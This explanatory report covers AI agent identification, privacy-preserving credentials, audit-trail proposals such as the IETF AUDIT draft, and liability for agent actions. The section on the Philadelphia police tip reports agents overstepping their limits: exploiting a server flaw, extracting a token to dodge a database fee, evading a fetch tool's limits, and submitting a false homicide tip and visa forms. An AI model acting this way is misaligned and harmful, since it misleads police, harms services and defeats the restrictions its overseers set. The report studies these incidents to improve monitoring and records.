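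This objection applies much less to some kinds of identification than to others. If ten million people use agents from one operator, and every agent signs with the operator's key, the signature alone hardly distinguishes Alice from the rest. But if she runs her own agent and signs with a key published on her own website, the signature identifies her everywhere. The safest choice for privacy may be an agent from a very large company, but that company then learns a great deal about her.

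Flanagan warns of what could happen but does not measure how often services already link agents this way. The history of web tracking gives good reason to expect such linking, because the same companies would have the same commercial incentives. Leaving a permanent identifier out of a new protocol is also much easier than removing one after millions of shops have built it into their systems.

### Proving authority without a name

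Flanagan's point that a service can check authority without knowing a name suggests one reply. The shop needs to know that someone will pay and where to deliver before it sells Alice a printer, but it doesn't need to know either to let her agent compare prices.

*Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), submitted to NIST by the digital identity software company SpruceID, mentions several techniques that could help. One is *selective disclosure*, in which an issuer signs a credential containing many facts and the agent reveals only the ones a service needs. Alice's agent could prove that she is over 18 without giving her name or date of birth.

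With *pairwise identifiers*, the agent uses a different identifier at each service. One way to generate them is to combine a secret k with the service's name in a keyed hash:

- Identifier at the shop = hash(k, "shop.example")
- Identifier at the airline = hash(k, "airline.example")

The shop sees the same identifier each time Alice's agent returns, so it can remember her preferences or ban an agent that misbehaves. The airline sees an unrelated identifier, and the two companies cannot link the two identifiers without k.

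A *status list* lets a service check whether an issuer has revoked a credential without revealing which credential it is checking. The issuer publishes one long list covering many credentials, and the service downloads the whole list and looks up the entry it needs.

If Alice's agent shows the same signed credential to two services, they may still be able to match the signatures, even if the agent revealed different facts to each. An issuer can prevent this by providing a supply of single-use credentials. Pairwise identifiers no longer keep the services from linking her activity once she gives both the same card number or home address, as she must for many purchases, so they protect browsing and inquiries much better than shopping.

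SpruceID's own advice shows how easily the two goals conflict. It recommends that an agent's identity information include its owner, its hardware and software, and a chain of delegation back to a responsible legal person. That is sensible for a company's payroll agent, but a shop that demanded the same information from every visitor could track them in detail. SpruceID also asked NIST for a demonstration that compares OAuth with credentials of this kind as an agent works across many organizations. The demonstration would be a good opportunity to test how much each organization learns.

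*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that lets people prove to an online service that they are human without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government, would give each person at most one. The holder would appear under a different pseudonym at every service, and neither the services nor the issuer could link those pseudonyms.

Adler and colleagues suggest that people could also use these credentials to vouch for AI assistants. If the shop limited a sale to two printers per person, it could count purchases by pseudonym. Alice could buy only two printers whether she sent one agent or fifty, and the shop would not need her name to enforce the limit. Web Bot Auth could not do this, because it identifies the operator and not the customer.

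A personhood credential would not show what Alice had asked the agent to do, so the shop would still need a delegation token or a mandate. She should also give the agent its own credential, linked to hers, because an agent that presented hers directly would appear to be human.

Credentials also carry social risks, many of which Adler and colleagues discuss. People can sell or lend their credentials, and some will have difficulty getting one. If most websites required credentials, the issuers would gain power over who can take part in online life. A shop that sells printers has little need for this kind of proof unless it has to limit each person's share of something scarce.

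Privacy also has a drawback for everyone else. If Alice's agent defrauds the shop, the shop can ban her pseudonym but cannot warn the airline about her. Letting an investigator recover a name under strict conditions would help with liability, but whoever can recover names can also misuse that ability.

### Excluding competing agents

A technique that hides Alice's name does not hide which agent she uses, which may matter more to the shop. Engadget reports that Amazon demonstrated its own shopping agent, "Buy for Me", in April 2025. If Amazon required agents to identify themselves, it could admit Buy for Me and refuse Comet.

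Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, reports Perplexity's claim on appeal that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements. Perplexity is not a neutral source, but shops that earn money from advertisements and upgrades do have a reason to keep out even well-behaved agents. Flanagan describes an agent that compares prices and completes a purchase without its user seeing an advertisement or an offer to upgrade.

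Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalized pages and may show customers products without regard to their shopping history. The Ninth Circuit found this a weak basis for an urgent ban, because customers who chose the Assistant would blame it for a bad result. The court also found Amazon's evidence of a security risk limited. It concluded that a ban would leave shoppers with less choice and hold back a young technology for no good reason.

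The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its partners object to giving companies "veto power" over how people view public web pages. Their argument is strongest for product pages that anyone can open without an account. The argument is weaker once an agent logs in, because the agent can then place orders and see past purchases, and a mistake costs the shop or the customer money.

Stronger identification can make exclusion easier. A shop that relies on user-agent strings can block only agents that describe themselves honestly, while one that requires signatures can refuse any agent not on its list. Large operators will probably get onto these lists first, either by signing contracts with shops or because the companies that filter web traffic already recognize them. A student's price-comparison agent may be good and have a valid key, yet still be refused by most shops.

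But a shop that cannot tell agents apart may block all automated visitors, including the student's agent. A signature lets an unknown agent build a record of good behavior under a name that others cannot copy. Whether identification helps or hurts newcomers depends mostly on how sites treat unknown or unsigned agents.

A shop could ask an agent for more proof of identity or permission only as the stakes rise. It could show its public pages to any agent that keeps to a reasonable number of requests, require an operator's signature before an agent uses a customer's account, and require the customer's signed approval before charging a card. It could publish these rules and apply them to its own agent too. This would deal with overload, fraud and mistaken orders without requiring Alice to identify herself while she is only browsing. But a shop that mainly objects to a rival's agent skipping its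 advertisements would have little reason to adopt such rules voluntarily.

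## Tracing an action to someone responsible

A shop that requires signatures can tell whose key signed an order. If the order is wrong, the customer, the agent's operator and the shop may still blame one another. Alice's company would have the same problem if Dana found a customer's home address, copied from record 14, in the finished report.

*Attribution* means finding out which agent sent the report. The *authorization history* covers who allowed the agent to send it, and on what terms. An *explanation* identifies what led the agent to include the address. *Liability* concerns who must answer for the leak, for instance by compensating the customer. Suppose the mail server's log has one entry: "10:41, alice, sent report to dana".

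| Question | Records that would help | What the entry offers |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent sent it? | The identifier of the agent instance, recorded by the mail server | The wrong name |
| Who allowed it? | Alice's grant, any delegation to other agents, her approval of the message | Nothing |
| What led to it? | Alice's request, the text of record 14, each draft, every tool call, the model version | Nothing |
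| Who must answer for it? | All of these, along with the relevant contracts and laws | Someone to blame |

The entry would look the same if Alice had attached the wrong file herself, if the assistant had misread her request, or if the reviewing agent had borrowed her token. Changing it to "assistant-7 for alice" would fix the attribution but wouldn't show whether Alice had approved this version of the report.

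The hardest thing to get from records is an explanation of why the agent acted as it did. The harness can save everything the model read, but that doesn't show which part mattered. The model's own account could be wrong, so a better test would be to run the task many times, with and without the suspicious sentence in record 14, and compare how often the address turns up. The company would need the complete context and settings, and the provider would still have to offer the same model. Even then, a difference in rates could show only that the sentence was a probable cause.

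### Records from every participant

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose a way to collect these records across several organizations. Mirja Kühlewind works at Ericsson and Henk Birkholz at Fraunhofer SIT, a German security research institute. Their draft has four types of record:

- **Interaction records** contain what people and agents said to each other, including prompts, replies, approvals and refusals.
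- **Action records** describe a tool call or other request at the point where it took effect.
- **Delegation records** state who gave authority to whom, with its scope and limits.
- **Authorization transition records** give the permissions before and after a change, what triggered the change and who was responsible.

Every record carries an identifier for the whole job and a reference to the earlier record that led to it. For Alice's report, a shortened trail might look like this:

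| Record | Type | Led to by | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interaction | | Alice asks for a report based on records 1–40 |
| 2 | Authorization transition | 1 | assistant-7 may now read records 1–40 |
| 3 | Action | 1 | assistant-7 reads record 14 |
| 4 | Delegation | 3 | assistant-7 lets reviewer-3 read records 12–17 until 10:30 |
| 5 | Action | 4 | reviewer-3 reads record 14 |
| 6 | Interaction | 5 | Alice approves sending the report to Dana |
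| 7 | Authorization transition | 6 | assistant-7 may now send one message to Dana |
| 8 | Action | 6 | assistant-7 sends the report |

An investigator can start from record 8 and follow the references back to Alice's request. Replaying the authorization transitions in order gives the permissions in force at any moment, so the investigator can confirm that the assistant had no permission to send mail before Alice approved. The investigator can also confirm that the reviewing agent opened record 14, but can't tell from the trail why neither that agent nor Alice objected to the address.

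Software on Alice's side logs her request and approval, the agents' software logs their actions and delegations, and the record server and mail server log what reached them. Kühlewind and Birkholz want those servers to log the request as they observed it, not as the agent reported it. If the assistant's log shows one sent message and the mail server's shows two, the investigator knows to look further. The draft carries the delegation chain both in the token's actor claims and in a simpler list for tracing, and no agent may remove or reorder earlier names in the chain.

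If a company runs all of this itself, outsiders have to trust it not to edit the trail. The draft offers two protections, which can be used together. With *attestation*, a record comes with evidence about the software that produced it and how that software was configured. This evidence ranges in strength from the agent's own signature to a signed report from protected hardware. With *transparency logging*, an outside service enters the record in an append-only log and returns a receipt.

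Logs of this kind usually rely on a *hash tree*. If the log has four records with hashes h₁ to h₄, the service combines them in pairs:

- a = hash(h₁, h₂)
- b = hash(h₃, h₄)
- root = hash(a, b)

The company then signs the root. The receipt for the third record contains h₄, a and the signed root. Anyone with the record and its receipt can compute h₃, use it to compute b and then the root, and compare the result with the signed root. If the company later edits the record, the hashes no longer match. Receipts stay small because the number of hashes in each grows with the logarithm of the number of records, so a log of a million records needs about 20 hashes per receipt.

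The log's operator could keep two versions of the tree and show them to different people, so Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that anyone who needs protection against a dishonest operator register records with several logs and compare them. If the assistant's software registers a false record at 10:42, the receipt proves only that the record has existed since then, not that it is true. The draft states that it cannot deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, with operators who all collude, or with the alignment of the model.

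Detailed records are also a privacy risk. Prompts often contain personal or confidential information, and more people may be able to read a transparency log than took part in the conversation. The draft therefore allows the log to hold only a hash, with the conversation stored elsewhere, although the hash still reveals when an interaction took place. The privacy risk from the shared job identifier is harder to solve. The identifier lets an auditor join records from different services, but the services could do the same, which is the linking that Flanagan fears. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it, or giving each service a different one where nobody needs to match the records.

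### The proposal at the IETF

In May 2026, Mirja Kühlewind and Henk Birkholz proposed an IETF working group named AUDIT, for Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability. Their proposed charter covers an architecture, common record formats, extensions to protocols such as OAuth, and deployment advice. It leaves auditing policy to others. They sent the idea to a mailing list three days before the deadline for requesting a *birds of a feather* session, where IETF participants discuss whether a subject deserves a working group.

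The IETF declined the request on July 6, according to the document history of Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026). A new version of the draft followed in September, and AUDIT got its session in San Francisco in November. Flanagan lists the session among meetings on agent identity but mentions no decision to form a working group. The September draft is still the work of two individuals and has no formal standing.

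### What a signature leaves open

Suppose the mail server has kept the assistant's signed request, with a receipt from a transparency log. If the signature is valid, something used the assistant's private key on exactly those bytes. To get from there to Alice's intentions, an investigator has to establish several other facts:

1. The company had issued that key to assistant-7.
2. Nobody had stolen the key or tricked the harness into using it.
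3. Alice had authorized the assistant to send this message.
4. Alice wanted the result.

Issuing records and grants can support most of this, but the last fact is about Alice's state of mind. Her device could provide stronger evidence by signing her approval together with a hash of the report she saw. The company could then check that Dana received the same file, which would rule out a switch after Alice approved it. The signature would not show that Alice had noticed the address on page nine, or read the report at all.

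People also sign paper contracts without reading them, and courts usually hold them to the terms. They do so because the law places the risk on the signer, even though a signature doesn't show what the signer was thinking. Whether someone who approves an agent's action should bear the same risk is a separate decision. The term "non-repudiation" can obscure this because it sounds as if a cryptographic check settles who is responsible.

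### The tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that some of its agents took on real websites: using a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a token or a fee to reach data, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool that fetches web pages.

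A valid credential can identify the wrong party. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project when it extracted a token from a public dashboard run by a state agency. With that token, the model searched the agency's database without paying the required fee. If the database logged only tokens, its log would have attributed those queries to the dashboard.

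In the best-known case, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, 2026, at 11:27 p.m., it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, which included a form for tips. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect. It submitted the form with the name and contact fields empty.

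The department's notification email went to spam, and nobody forwarded the tip to investigators. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that officials did not explain why. Anthropic found the tip in its records on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The department says the company told police nine days later, on October 7, while Anthropic's report gives October 8. The department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

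Attribution was impossible from the form alone but easy once Anthropic found the transcript. It is less clear whether the model exceeded its authorization. Anthropic had forbidden it to buy anything, open or use accounts, type in personal data, or "submit anything destructive". The instructions did not mention forms, so the answer depends on whether a false statement to the police counts as "destructive", as a careful employee would surely have thought.

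Anthropic believes that the model was producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, though its view may change. It attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction that keeps it from completing a task. This explanation fits the fee-gated database well but the police tip poorly, since nothing had blocked the model there. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) objects that the model's purpose makes no difference to the recipient, because nothing in a tip form distinguishes an example from testimony.

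### Which records would have helped

Anthropic already had the most important record, the transcript, but nobody looked at it for ten weeks. Novaknown reports that the company began reviewing old tests in July, started with cybersecurity, and left tests it considered less risky, such as the one with random websites, until last.

The number of transcripts was part of the difficulty. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 481 million transcripts after the break-ins during its security tests. Software first looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found no other incidents as serious as the four break-ins. A search for break-ins can easily miss a polite message in a web form, and the police tip was still undiscovered when Anthropic published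 the result on September 9.

| Record | Would it have shortened the delay? | Would it have prevented the tip? |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Not without someone to review it | No |
| Action record marking every form sent to an outside site, with an alert | Yes, probably to a day or so | No |
| Signature on the request identifying Anthropic | Only if the department had noticed it | Only if the site refused tips from agents |
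| Delegation record naming the employee in charge of the test | Perhaps by a few days, after the discovery | No |
| Receipt from a transparency log | No | No |

The action record is the most useful of these because people can search it by type of action. A daily list of all forms that Anthropic's agents had submitted to outside sites would have been far shorter than the transcripts, and a police tip form would have stood out. The list might also have revealed 20 incomplete visa applications that, according to reports relayed by Novaknown, Anthropic's agents submitted through a State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. An alert after the first could have led Anthropic to stop the rest.

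Most of what the public knows about the model's side of this incident comes from Anthropic, which also ran the test and kept the transcript. The department's tip records independently confirm that the submission exists and when it arrived, but not what instructions the model had. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight group, told TechCrunch the disclosure showed the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification". If Anthropic had registered a hash of the transcript in July and received a receipt, an auditor could now use the receipt to check that nobody had changed the transcript since.

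None of these records would have shortened the last nine days much. Anthropic found the tip and shut down the test on the same day, but told the police only after completing a technical review. A rule requiring notice within, say, 24 hours would have reduced that delay more than better logging.

Preventing the tip would have required a check before the form was submitted, or a test that used copies of websites. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is satisfied with its monitoring. Anthropic had explained earlier that its blocking monitor for sandbox escapes also ends the task and alerts a person. That monitor might not have raised an alarm here, because the Haiku test was supposed to visit real websites. Anthropic says its newer tools blocked all the October cases when it tried them, and Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false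 tip* (2026) reports that the company is also changing how it trains its models.

### When an agent exceeds its instructions

In an example from Kühlewind and Birkholz, a traveler asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveler ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be canceled.

The law has long had rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. An agent's purchase binds the customer if the customer permitted it, or gave the seller good reason to believe they had. Otherwise the seller can usually make a claim against the agent. Employers also generally have to pay for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, even when the employee disobeyed an instruction. These rules assume that the agent is a person, who can be sued if nobody else is responsible.

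Since software can't be sued, American law mostly treats it as a tool. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American agency law, calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", even when they malfunction in ways nobody anticipated. The Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's Assistant a tool in August 2026, although it was interpreting an anti-hacking law and did not decide who pays for an agent's mistakes. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which allows automated systems to form contracts that no person has reviewed. The traveler would therefore probably owe the airline for the ticket and have to recover the money from whoever caused the error. The act lets individuals undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a company's automated system, such as a mistyped quantity, but it is unclear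 whether a mistake by the individual's own agent would qualify.

Treating the agent as a tool works less well when its user could neither foresee nor prevent the error. Responsibility can then fall on the company that offers the agent. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on the airline's website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

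Developers may also be held responsible for an agent's actions. A California law in force since January 2026 prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. ABC News reports a lawsuit against OpenAI over claims that its agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during a security test.

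The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. People who suffer injury, property damage or loss of data from a defective product will not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help the traveler. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. This gives developers a strong reason to keep good records.

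Criminal law is harder to apply because many offenses require a guilty state of mind. Pennsylvania, for example, makes it a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offense while knowing that one has none. The Philadelphia tip fits the first half of this offense. But no one at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it, and the statute was written for people, so a prosecutor would struggle to identify an offender even though the facts are hardly in dispute.

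Whether an AI agent can be sued does not depend on whether a computer system treats it as a security principal. Backup programs have had their own accounts for decades and cannot be sued, while a company can be sued whether or not it has an account. Lawmakers could create a legal entity for AI agents, such as the "A-corp", but they would also have to ensure that it had money or insurance to pay claims.

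The agent's identifier matters legally as evidence. If the traveler's agent correctly passed on the request for a cheap fare and the booking agency's agent changed it to business class, matching records from both agents would give the traveler a good claim against the agency. If the only record is the airline's, with the traveler's name on the ticket, the traveler will probably have to pay.
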